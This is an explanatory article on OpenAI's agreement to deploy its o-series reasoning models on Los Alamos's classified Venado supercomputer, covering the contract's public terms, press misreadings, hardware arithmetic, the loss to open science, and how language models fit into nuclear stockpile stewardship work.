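# OpenAI's models at the US National Laboratories

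## The laboratories, the models and the agreement of January 2025

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an agreement to supply its newest artificial intelligence (AI) models to the US National Laboratories, the 17 research laboratories overseen by the Department of Energy (DOE). OpenAI agreed to put one of the models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists from the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories would share it. Los Alamos published its own announcement the same day. Some later accounts place these events in 2026, but both announcements are dated January 2025.

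Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the agreement in Washington at a company event named "Building to Win: AI Economics", according to CNBC's *OpenAI partners with U.S. National Laboratories on scientific research, nuclear weapons security* (2025). Axios reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* that members of Congress, congressional staff and representatives of the Trump administration attended. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, was due to give them an off-the-record demonstration of capabilities that the company planned to release by the end of March. OpenAI had never previewed unreleased technology for US officials before, according to Axios.

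Donald Trump had taken office ten days earlier, and reporters read the agreement in that light. Altman had given $1 million to the inauguration and had appeared with the president the week before to announce Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres in the United States. Engadget, in *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, saw the agreement as another attempt to win favour with the new administration. The dates support only part of that reading. OpenAI and Los Alamos had been working together on using AI in biology laboratories since the summer of 2024, under the previous president. An agreement to put a commercial model on a weapons laboratory's computer can hardly have been negotiated in ten days, though the timing and audience of the announcement could be chosen more freely.

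### The laboratories and the contractors that run them

The National Laboratories range from Fermilab near Chicago, which does particle physics, to Idaho National Laboratory, which develops reactors. Three of them work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Los Alamos and California's Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque, engineers the other parts that turn an explosive into a usable weapon. All three also do a good deal of science unrelated to warheads.

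DOE owns the laboratories but hires contractors to run all except one. A contractor may be a university, a company or a consortium formed for the purpose, and it employs the scientists. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background report for Congress, traces the arrangement to the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists it could not easily recruit under its own rules. Contractors are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring. DOE sponsors 16 of these centres. The seventeenth laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is the exception, and its staff work directly for the government.

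A centre of this kind is allowed to see government data, including sensitive and proprietary data, that an ordinary supplier would never see. In return, as Gallo explains, federal procurement rules require it to act in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its activities to the agency that sponsors it. Contracts run for up to five years at a time, but agencies can renew them, and one DOE laboratory, Pacific Northwest, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

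DOE calls the contract a "management and operating" contract. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and keeps control over security, safety and spending at the laboratories that office supervises, while the contractor handles day-to-day operations. NNSA's three laboratories follow the same pattern with different operators. The figures below are for fiscal year 2023 and come from *At a Glance* (2025), a collection of profiles of the National Laboratories. The staff numbers cover all employees, not only scientists.

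| Weapons laboratory | Contractor | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | 11,591 | $4.0 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 9,291 | $3.2 billion |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 14,368 | $4.6 billion |

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Los Alamos's makes clear who signed the agreement with OpenAI. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had signed an agreement "with the U.S. National Laboratories", a collective name for 17 institutions with separate operators. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that it had itself entered a partnership with OpenAI. Axios called the arrangement a deal with the government. Triad could have signed for Los Alamos alone, several contractors could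 have signed together, or DOE could have signed without them.

### What OpenAI was offering

OpenAI's models are language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply, one small piece at a time. To make one, a developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers and runs an enormous amount of text through them, changing them slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. This is called training, and the resulting numbers are the model weights, which are, for practical purposes, the model. Running the model to get answers is called inference. It takes far less computing power than training, though still more than a desktop computer can offer for a model of this size.

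ChatGPT users never handle the model's weights. Their questions travel over the internet to a data centre, where the company's machines run the model and send back the answers. A computer with no internet connection cannot work this way, so someone has to copy the weights onto it. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model without asking its developer. Neither announcement mentions weights, but they are why a promise to "install" a model is a bigger step for an AI company than a promise of access, even where the contract sets tight conditions on the copy.

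A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. In January 2025 the term applied to o1, the model that OpenAI named in the agreement, but newer models overtook o1 within months.

Unlike OpenAI's earlier models, o1 was a reasoning model. OpenAI trained it to work through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before answering, whereas a conventional language model begins its answer at once. In those steps, o1 can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. This takes extra time and computing power on every question. It helps most where an answer depends on many earlier results being right, as in mathematics, programming and much of physics, so a physics laboratory might care more about reasoning models than about a fluent chatbot. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version that December. It had also demonstrated a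 successor, o3, in December, but had not yet released it.

The National Laboratories had access to OpenAI's models before the agreement. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its staff had already worked with OpenAI to assess o1's reasoning, and researchers across the National Laboratories were regularly using OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", including designing new materials and developing quantum algorithms.

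### The public terms

OpenAI's only disclosures about the terms are a few paragraphs in a blog post. Its central commitment, stated in one sentence, was to work with Microsoft, then its main investor and supplier of computing power, to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado.

OpenAI could have satisfied the wording with any model in the o-series, its first line of reasoning models, which ranged from the small and cheap to the most capable. o3 was on the way, and the company probably wanted to avoid committing to a model that would be out of date by the time engineers had it running. Los Alamos National Laboratory eventually got o3. The laboratory had described the promise more generously, as the installation of OpenAI's "latest o-series models", in the plural. Neither party wrote anything about replacements once the o-series fell behind.

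Los Alamos had opened the Venado supercomputer in 2024. It runs on about 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, according to the Albuquerque Journal article *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research*. Each superchip combines a conventional processor with a graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs, and both are from Nvidia. OpenAI described Venado as a supercomputer for breakthroughs in "materials science, renewable energy, astrophysics, and more", and said that researchers from three of the 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

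OpenAI then listed six uses for its models:

- accelerating basic science
- finding new ways to treat and prevent disease
- strengthening cybersecurity and protecting the power grid
- developing US energy resources and infrastructure
- detecting biological, cyber and other threats before they emerge
- deepening the understanding of fundamental mathematics and high-energy physics

OpenAI addressed nuclear weapons separately, in the paragraph after the list. It wrote that the laboratories also lead a programme in "nuclear security" that aims at "reducing the risk of nuclear war" and keeping nuclear materials and weapons safe around the world. The company called this use "highly consequential" and committed to supporting it, subject to a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with those of its researchers who hold security clearances (government permission to handle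 secret information).

This promise is the only safeguard in the public terms. OpenAI did not say who would carry out the review. Engadget took the company's cleared researchers to be responsible for both the review and the consultations, but the wording could equally mean that the laboratories or NNSA would do the review, with OpenAI's researchers advising. Under Engadget's reading, a private company can decline a particular use of its model in nuclear work, whereas under the other it can only comment. OpenAI also gave no criteria for the review and did not say what happens to a use case that fails it. It did not repeat the promise when it described the Venado deployment again in December 2025 and July 2026.

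The phrase "nuclear security" is also narrower than the weapons laboratories' work. It suggests guarding plutonium and preventing proliferation, but the laboratories' largest task is maintaining the US arsenal, which OpenAI's paragraph neither includes nor excludes. Some press reports misread OpenAI in a different way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* applied the company's phrase about reducing the risk of nuclear war to the whole partnership, when OpenAI had used it for a programme that the laboratories already ran.

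The rest of OpenAI's post contains expectations rather than binding commitments. The company mentioned its earlier work with Los Alamos on whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and wrote that it anticipated wider safety collaborations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also looked forward to further government projects with Microsoft.

### Two announcements on one day

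Los Alamos's announcement lists the same six uses in almost the same words but a different order, so the two organisations evidently drafted from common material. OpenAI introduced the list as key ways in which the laboratories "will" use its models, while Los Alamos made a much weaker commitment, introducing it as examples of what such collaborations can accomplish.

The more important difference is that only Los Alamos said Venado would move to "a secure, classified network", meaning a closed computer network on which people with clearances may handle secret information. OpenAI's post does not use the word "classified", and a reader who saw only that post would have pictured a machine used mainly for open science, with some nuclear work. Scientists did use Venado in its first year for research on materials, disease and the electricity grid, but the model would run on it as a classified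 machine. In August 2025 NNSA announced that the models were working and wrote that "the plan was always to move the machine to a secure network" (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025). From then on Venado would serve science related to national security, with the ageing of plutonium as the first example.

Some of the six uses are poorly suited to a classified machine at a weapons laboratory. Most people who look for new medical treatments or study the fundamental forces have no clearance and want to publish. Detecting biological and cyber threats suits the machine much better. Much of the list therefore makes sense only as a description of what the laboratories could do with OpenAI's models in general, through the ordinary internet access they already had. Gizmodo missed this and presented all six as problems for the "OpenAI-powered supercomputer" to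 solve.

The Los Alamos announcement does not mention Microsoft, the review of use cases or OpenAI's cleared researchers, all of which OpenAI had included in its own. The body of the announcement also never uses the word "nuclear", although nuclear weapons are the laboratory's main work, and refers throughout to "national security research". The public commitment to review nuclear uses therefore comes only from OpenAI. NNSA did not mention it in August either.

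Together, the two texts describe a commercial reasoning model on a classified computer, for use by the three laboratories that look after the US nuclear arsenal. Only the supplier has mentioned any form of review.

### The figure of 15,000 scientists

The most widely repeated number from the announcement was 15,000. OpenAI used it once, to describe the size of the laboratories, writing that they "host approximately 15,000 scientists" in many different fields. The next sentence begins "Under this agreement" and is about Venado and its three laboratories.

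The press treated the headcount as a number of users. CNBC reported that up to 15,000 scientists "may be able to access" the o1 series, while Engadget wrote that OpenAI would provide access to approximately 15,000. Albuquerque Journal went furthest, reporting that up to 15,000 scientists across DOE's laboratories would have access to Venado itself and to the models on it. It attributed this to OpenAI's news release, though the same article reported that the machine was going onto a classified network. OpenAI may have told reporters more than it published. However, the published text contains no promise of access for 15,000 people, and it contradicts the claim about Venado, since OpenAI offered the machine to only three of the 17 laboratories.

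In a note on the "AI Jam" of February 2025, a day when laboratory scientists tried AI models on their research problems, OpenAI also described the January agreement as one to deploy its reasoning models on Venado. It did not describe a programme of access for every laboratory.

Even as a headcount, the number is hard to compare with official counts of the laboratories' staff, which vary widely depending on who is included. In November 2025, DOE cited "roughly 40,000 DOE scientists, engineers, and technical staff" when it launched its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, energy and national security (*Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025, reposted by Los Alamos). Earlier counts that left out technical staff were lower. In January 2017 Ernest Moniz, the outgoing Secretary of Energy, put the number of scientists and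 engineers at the laboratories at more than 20,000, in a statement posted by Berkeley Lab. The Department of Energy's *National Laboratories and Technology Centers* (2008) gave more than 30,000, but its list also included technology centres.

Counts that include everyone at the laboratories are higher still. The DOE Office of Science's *DOE Laboratory DEI and Workforce Demographics* lists over 50,000 employees, plus more than 45,000 visiting scientists, students and facility users a year. *The National Laboratories' 'Horizon Scan'*, from the Council on Competitiveness, a business and research lobby group, gives a figure of 80,000 people.

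OpenAI's 15,000 is lower than all of these. It may be right if it excludes engineers and technicians, but the company gave no source or definition. The 15,000 and DOE's 40,000 count different people, and neither includes users, so they don't show that the agreement covered some 38 per cent of the workforce. The announcements also contain no estimate of how many people could use Venado. The three weapons laboratories had 35,250 staff between them in 2023, according to *At a Glance*, but only those with a clearance, an account and a reason to use the machine would count.

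Eighteen months later, OpenAI did publish a number of users for a different offer. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), it committed $4 million of access to Codex, its tool for programming and technical work, to approximately 2,000 researchers in the Genesis Mission, some of them at universities. That is about $2,000 each. Unlike the 15,000 figure, this was a promise to a stated number of people. It doesn't measure total use, because laboratories may well have bought access for many more people themselves.

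### What is public about the contract

The contract does not appear to be public. OpenAI wrote that it had "signed an agreement", but neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos gave its price, duration or legal form in January 2025. NNSA also gave none of these details when it announced the launch in August. No copy seems to have been released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records.

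Without the agreement's legal form, it is unclear who was paying whom. National Laboratories often work with companies through a cooperative research and development agreement, under which both sides contribute to joint research and the laboratory may provide staff, facilities and equipment but no money. If OpenAI's agreement is of that kind, the company received no fee under it and presumably wanted something else, such as expert feedback or help with safety testing. Triad could instead have used DOE money to buy the model under a subcontract, as it buys other software, in which case a payment might appear in federal spending records. A free licence is also conceivable. Los Alamos and NNSA both preferred the word "partnership", which is compatible with all of these arrangements.

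DOE should know the answer even if it did not sign the agreement. Under the disclosure duty that Gallo describes, the contractor must inform its sponsoring agency but not the public, so NNSA is entitled to learn what Triad has agreed to.

The public record also omits other terms one would expect in a contract for a model on a classified computer. It does not show who owns the installed copy, what must happen to it when the agreement ends, whether OpenAI may learn anything from the way scientists use it, whether either side can stop a particular use, or who bears the loss if the model's mistakes cause damage.

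OpenAI has been more forthcoming about its later dealings with DOE. The two signed a memorandum of understanding in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) makes clear both the form of the agreement and the counterparty. The memorandum sets up a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, and leaves specific projects to follow-on agreements. It cannot be treated as the January contract, because the model had by then been running on Venado for months, and OpenAI listed that deployment among its existing work with the laboratories.

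After public controversy over its contract with the Pentagon, OpenAI published an account of the safeguards: the military would reach the models only through the cloud, OpenAI's own safety systems would stay in place, and cleared OpenAI staff would remain involved. The public terms of the laboratories' agreement include only the last of these. A model on a closed government supercomputer is not obviously a cloud service, and OpenAI has not said which of its safety systems, if any, were installed on Venado with the model.

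The Intercept (2026) used a freedom-of-information request to get heavily redacted Pentagon documents in which the military asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines a request. OpenAI replied that it had rejected this wording, which came from an earlier draft, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The same issue must have come up at Los Alamos in some form, because OpenAI trains its public models to refuse detailed questions about building nuclear weapons, and the people sharing Venado ask such questions as part of their work. Nobody outside the arrangement knows what the agreement provides about refusals.

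## How OpenAI's o3 was installed on the Venado supercomputer

Los Alamos first announced Venado in May 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer*. That was half a year before ChatGPT was released, and the lab did not buy the machine to run OpenAI's models. The computer maker HPE built it with Nvidia's chips, and officials from DOE, NNSA and both companies cut the ribbon on 15 April 2024, according to insideHPC's *Los Alamos Announces Nvidia-HPE AI Supercomputer ‘Venado’* (2024).

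Three months later, laboratory staff described their plans in Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*. The laboratory's weapons and science sides had both paid for Venado. Jim Lujan, who managed the high-performance computing programme, expected to "cleave off a portion of Venado" for classified work at some point in the machine's life, but had no date. OpenAI had just begun its biology collaboration with the laboratory, and Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI's software would not run on Venado. But Lujan thought it "entirely feasible" that OpenAI might have a role in classified work on other machines.

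By January 2025, Los Alamos had decided to move all of Venado to classified use and install OpenAI's models on it. Some classified use had always been planned, but Lujan had described moving only part of the machine. Officials later said the full move had been the plan all along.

### A year of open science

Venado spent its first year on unclassified work. One team used it to build a neural network that predicts how and when materials break. Most scientific networks of this kind had fewer than a million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and researchers had to retrain them for each new material. The team's network had 3 billion parameters and worked for steel, tungsten, aluminium, shale and a plastic-bonded explosive, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025).

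The project did not always need a computer as large as Venado. The team found that networks with a few million parameters sometimes also worked well on new materials, and it ran most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, an older Los Alamos supercomputer for open science. The work was relevant to weapons, since the laboratory also wants to know how metals and high explosives fragment.

### The briefcases and the change of network

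OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In May, a company representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights. This account comes from Vox's April 2026 article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating, a correspondent who toured the computing centre that January. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory described the delivery in its announcements.

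Sources disagree about when Venado changed networks. Vox puts the move in August 2025, but Los Alamos's texts suggest it happened in the spring. On 8 May, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that Venado would take on national security threats "as it moves to a classified network". Mark Chadwick, who directs simulation and computation there, said in the same text that the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that the machine had moved "earlier this year", which would be unusual wording for a move made that same month. A community newsletter of 11 June, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), still described the move as upcoming, but it is weak evidence of the date because it reprinted the January announcement word for word.

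The spring date has better support. Keating may have taken August from the announcement, or the laboratory may have disconnected Venado in May and finished preparing it for classified work in August. If the laboratory's dates are right, Venado was leaving the open network, or had already left it, when o3's weights arrived. If Vox is right, o3 could have spent up to three months on a computer still used for open research, though no laboratory document mentions such a period.

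On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that the installation was working. Kevin Weil of OpenAI was at the laboratory that day. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called it the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security "on a government computing resource like Venado". The two announcements are nearly identical, but Los Alamos named o3, while NNSA referred to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models". The plural may mean there was a second model, perhaps the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI had released with o3. Los Alamos also called o3 the latest, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

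### Reaching the model from a desk

Scientists use o3 from their desktop computers, typing questions much as they would in ChatGPT, according to Vox. Laboratory officials would not let the Vox reporter try it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

Some of those users are at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, a long way from the machine, and neither NNSA nor the laboratories have described how they connect. A classified network can link several sites over encrypted lines. Each user needs a clearance and a work-related reason to see the information on it.

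Even on such a network, o3 has access to only some of the laboratory's secrets. Keating wrote that the chatbot "now has access" to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons, but Grider also showed him a robotic tape library containing nuclear data too sensitive to put on any accessible network. Even with the other data, o3 can use only what a user or a connected program gives it.

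Besides Venado, NNSA has a classified cloud for large-scale computing, which it set up with Amazon Web Services and announced in June 2026 (NNSA, 2026). The cloud is for "Secret/Restricted Data". Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons.

### What "10 exaflops" means

Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each with a graphics processor that Nvidia calls a Hopper. It also has 920 Grace CPU Superchips, each with 144 conventional processor cores and no graphics processor. Vox's count of 3,480 superchips includes both types. The Hoppers do nearly all the computation for a language model.

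Press reports usually give Venado's speed as 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion calculations a second. Data Center Dynamics noted at the opening that Los Alamos had not confirmed the machine's computing power. The figure is easy to reconstruct, however, from the chip speeds in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026), a newsletter about a future machine. It lists a Hopper at 4 petaflops, or 4 million billion calculations a second:

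2,560 chips × 4 petaflops = 10,240 petaflops, or about 10.2 exaflops

Those 4 petaflops depend on two conditions. First, the chip must work with 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values, whereas the 64-bit numbers of ordinary scientific computing carry about 16 decimal digits. Language models still work with such coarse numbers because each result combines a great many of them and small errors tend to cancel out. Second, half of the model's weights must be zero, in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them, which is called "sparse" arithmetic. Without that pattern, the chip runs at about half the speed and Venado's peak drops to roughly 5 exaflops. No real program reaches even that, because chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them.

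The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by a different measure, their speed at solving an enormous set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Venado's TOP500 entry gives its speed as 98.51 petaflops, about a hundredth of the advertised figure. That placed it 11th in June 2024. Its score stayed the same, but it fell to 13th that November and 19th in June 2025 because other organisations had installed faster machines. By Keating's account, it had since slipped to 22nd.

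Venado's 10 exaflops can't be compared with scores on the 64-bit test used for the main TOP500 ranking. China's LineShine, which led that ranking in June 2026, scored 2.2 exaflops according to TOP500 (2026), so a direct comparison would make Venado look faster. On the 64-bit test, LineShine is about 22 times faster than Venado. On TOP500's separate test for machines that mix high and low precision, LineShine reached 7.9 exaflops and came only fourth because it has no graphics processors.

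Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that share Venado, also owns El Capitan, which ranked second on the June 2026 list and is about 18 times as fast as Venado in 64-bit arithmetic. Los Alamos has not publicly explained why OpenAI's model was installed on the slower machine. The most likely reason is that El Capitan uses AMD chips, while Venado has the same Nvidia graphics processors that AI companies were using in their own data centres, so engineers would have had far less software to rewrite.

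### How many chips a model needs

OpenAI has never published o3's size, so the following example uses a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters to illustrate the scale of the problem. The figure is not an estimate of o3's size.

If each parameter takes 8 bits (one byte), the weights fill a trillion bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes. Each Hopper has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, according to Los Alamos's newsletter, so holding the weights takes at least 11 superchips. At 16 bits per parameter, a more precise format that developers also use, it would take 21.

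An operator would want spare memory, because the model also uses it to keep a running record of the conversation, and a reasoning model's intermediate steps can add thousands of words to that record. Sixteen superchips would provide 1,536 gigabytes, leaving about a third free for these records. Sixteen superchips are well under 1 per cent of Venado, so the whole machine could in principle run 160 such copies at once. The laboratory has not published how it divides Venado between o3 and simulations.

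Memory limits a model's speed as well as its size, because the chips must read the weights they hold to produce each small piece of text. Spread over 16 superchips, the imaginary model leaves 62.5 gigabytes on each, and a Hopper reads at least 4,000 gigabytes a second. One pass therefore takes about 16 thousandths of a second, which adds about 64 pieces of text a second to each answer. An answer with 10,000 pieces of hidden reasoning would take more than two and a half minutes. Real systems do better, because one pass can serve many users at once and many large models read only some of their weights for each piece, but a reasoning model can still keep a large computer busy.

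By the same arithmetic, the weights in the briefcases could have fit on a thousand-gigabyte portable drive the size of a pack of cards. OpenAI brought guards because the weights were valuable, as the section on security explains.

### What a closed installation changes

With ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI can record every question, look for misuse and suspend the account. On Venado, the prompts and answers stay on the classified network. This is the main attraction for the laboratories, whose staff could not lawfully type a weapon design into a public website, but it also prevents OpenAI from monitoring the model remotely. Unless OpenAI's cleared staff see the records, any supervision falls to the laboratories and NNSA.

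The model also has no live internet access on Venado. In ChatGPT, o3 can search the web before it answers, but on Venado it can use only its training and the material that users supply. It can't draw on a paper published last week until someone copies the paper onto the network.

Giving o3 a secret report does not train it, because the model uses the text only to produce its answer and its weights do not change. Keating wrote that records of past nuclear tests are now "training data for artificial intelligence", which may well refer to smaller models that the laboratory trains itself. No public source shows that anyone has retrained o3 on such records.

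To update a model on a closed machine, someone has to bring the new weights in physically, and laboratory staff then have to check, install and test them. By comparison, OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT overnight without its users doing anything. Even a small fix to o3 doesn't reach the copy at Los Alamos until the next delivery. One advantage for research is that the model does not change halfway through a study, and a scientist can put the same question to the same model a year later.

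Capacity is also fixed at Los Alamos, which has 2,560 Hopper GPUs. When too many people use the model at once, they have to wait or the laboratory has to take chips away from other work. A cloud company that runs short could instead shift chips from another customer.

### Whether Los Alamos has installed a later model

No public document names a model later than o3 on Venado. Keating's April 2026 article mentions only o3. Four months later, the Los Alamos National Laboratory fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) still presented Venado as the laboratory's AI supercomputer but named no model.

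The lack of any announcement is only weak evidence that o3 was not replaced, because the laboratory has no duty to announce an upgrade to a classified machine and might prefer not to. But it did publicise the first installation, with statements from NNSA, Nvidia and OpenAI, and would probably have mentioned a second. A switch to GPT-5 or anything newer would also go beyond the agreement's public wording, which covers only the o-series. That wording does allow o3-pro, a version of o3 released in June 2025 that spends longer on each question, but there is no public record of it on Venado. Scientists on the classified network were therefore probably still using o3 in the summer of 2026, more than a year after its release.

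Venado runs other AI software besides OpenAI's. NVIDIA wrote in June 2026 that Los Alamos runs a research agent called URSA on the machine. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. The laboratory designed URSA to propose hypotheses, plan experiments, launch simulations and analyse the results. NVIDIA did not specify which language model URSA uses on Venado.

### What Microsoft did

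Microsoft's role in the deployment is unclear. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on it but did not say what Microsoft would do, and only thanked the company for an "enduring partnership that helped make these advances possible". Axios reported that both companies would deploy the model.

Los Alamos National Laboratory did not mention Microsoft in its January announcement or in August, when it named Nvidia and OpenAI as AI industry leaders with which it had built relationships. NNSA's version does not mention Microsoft either, nor did Keating in describing the delivery of the weights.

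At least two explanations would reconcile these accounts. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres and knew how to divide them among many chips, so its engineers may have helped prepare the software for Venado without the laboratory's knowledge. Or Microsoft's role may have been commercial. OpenAI called it its "preferred partner for AI compute infrastructure", and such a partner might expect to be consulted before a model ran on someone else's hardware. OpenAI promised that Microsoft would be involved, but nobody has since described its role publicly, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

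### The cost to open science

The change of network "cut off a number of ongoing scientific research projects", according to Vox. Los Alamos has not published a list or count of them. In its own series on Venado's first year, the lab celebrated the results and introduced the move as the next step, but did not mention what would have to stop. Researchers without clearances lost access to the machine. Those with clearances could in principle continue on the closed network, but they would need a review before publishing anything.

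Some of this work could have continued if the laboratory had moved only part of Venado, as Lujan planned in July 2024. The August 2026 fact sheet still lists medical discovery and energy security among the areas Venado advances. Either some of that research continues on the classified side or the laboratory reused an older description.

The replacement Los Alamos promised has been delayed. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to deploy another AI machine "dedicated to basic scientific research" in 2026. Two months later Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two machines, Mission and Vision, both due in 2027. Keating was still expecting them in the summer of 2026. In July 2026 NNSA (2026) wrote that a single server would arrive that summer for testing and that it expected to fully deploy the two systems in 2027 and 2028. Scientists who lost Venado in the spring of 2025 will therefore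 have waited about two years, and possibly three, for a comparable machine.

### Mission and Vision

Vision will replace what open science lost. It will run unclassified work on materials, nuclear science, energy and medicine, and the laboratory describes its AI capabilities as similar to Mission's. A third new computer, Veritas, will serve research projects that the laboratory chooses and funds itself, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). When Los Alamos announced Mission and Vision, it made the project conditional on money from Congress.

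Mission will be entirely classified. It will replace Crossroads, on which the weapons laboratories run many of their largest simulations. HPE will build it in three parts. Ranger, which has only conventional processors, will run the most complicated three-dimensional simulations. Sandstone will run smaller simulations and train AI models, including ones with more than 500 billion parameters. Starlight will run inference with frontier models, as Venado does now.

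Sandstone and Starlight will use Nvidia's Rubin graphics processors, which are two generations newer than Hopper. The first three rows of the table below come from the Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter, and the last repeats the calculation for the imaginary trillion-parameter model.

| Per graphics processor | Hopper (Venado) | Rubin (Mission) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit sparse speed | 4 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
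| Memory | 96 GB | 280 GB |
| Rate of reading from memory | 4–5 TB per second | 22 TB per second |
| Chips needed to hold the example model's weights | 11 | 4 |

In July 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory promised that each Rubin would deliver "over 12 times the AI performance" of a Hopper. The speeds in the table differ by a factor of less than nine, but the higher figure is consistent with the newsletter's separate estimate of a 10- to 15-fold improvement in running models.

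Starlight will be much smaller than Venado. It consists of two racks, and Nvidia's design puts 72 Rubin graphics processors in each rack, with links fast enough for them to share their memory. One rack will have about 20,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of 20 copies of the trillion-parameter model. If both racks are full, their 144 processors will have a peak speed of about 5 exaflops, compared with 10 for Venado by the same method, which has about 20 times as many graphics processors.

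Los Alamos scheduled delivery of Starlight for November 2026 and of Ranger and Sandstone for September 2027. Mission as a whole is due to begin regular classified service in March 2028, although in October 2025 the laboratory had expected it to be operational in 2027.

The newsletter does not name a company whose models will run on Starlight. OpenAI is an obvious candidate, but its public commitment covers only Venado. In the August 2026 fact sheet, the laboratory also asked for sustained national investment to build its own "frontier-class AI models" from its experimental data, including the records of weapons tests.

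## What the models do in nuclear weapons work

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests from 1945 to September 1992. Its warheads stayed in service after testing stopped, so the weapons laboratories needed other ways to know the warheads would still work. NNSA calls this task stockpile stewardship. According to Vox, Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network to help with this work.

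### How the laboratories manage without tests

In a modern warhead, conventional explosives surround a plutonium core, called the pit, and crush it until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Scientists can study the crushing without the chain reaction. At one Los Alamos facility, they implode mock materials and film them at high speed with giant X-ray machines, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

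A simulation program divides a nuclear weapon into a mesh of small cells and uses the equations of physics to calculate how pressure, temperature and motion change in each cell over a tiny step of time, then repeats this for the next step. Scientists check the program against measurements from past nuclear tests before they use it on untested conditions, such as a corroded part. Gary Grider, the computing director at Los Alamos, told Vox that the laboratory can take a simulated weapon, "give it the disease that we want" and blow it up a thousand different ways. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, recalled that computing in the 1980s was far too primitive to replace a test.

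Measurements from the old Nevada tests become a weaker check on a weapon as its design differs more from the ones tested there. Replacing a worn part with an identical one raises few doubts, but a new explosive or warhead raises many more, and several hoped-for uses of AI involve changes that large.

### Where a language model fits

o3 does not solve the equations. It generates text, and if it gives a pressure from memory, nothing in the answer shows whether the number is right. It is more useful in the work around the calculation, much of which consists of text anyway: programs, input files, test reports and plans for experiments.

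Code is the easiest case because a scientist can check a model's program by running it on a problem with a known answer. A model can translate an old routine into a newer programming language, look for errors or prepare the input for a simulation. Grider, a career programmer, told Vox, "I hope to hell we can get out of the code business." But the laboratories have not published an example of o3 writing or correcting weapons code.

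The U.S. Department of Energy wrote in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* that much of its archive of experiments and weapons tests exists only as written notes, printed pages or photographs. Someone has to scan and label these before a model can search them. "No doubt there's interesting stuff in there they haven't found," Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, told Scientific American.

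A model can also suggest new materials, or propose the experiment that would best decide between two explanations. Testing these suggestions takes much more work than producing them. Simulations can rule out poor candidates, but chemists still have to make the remaining materials and engineers have to try them.

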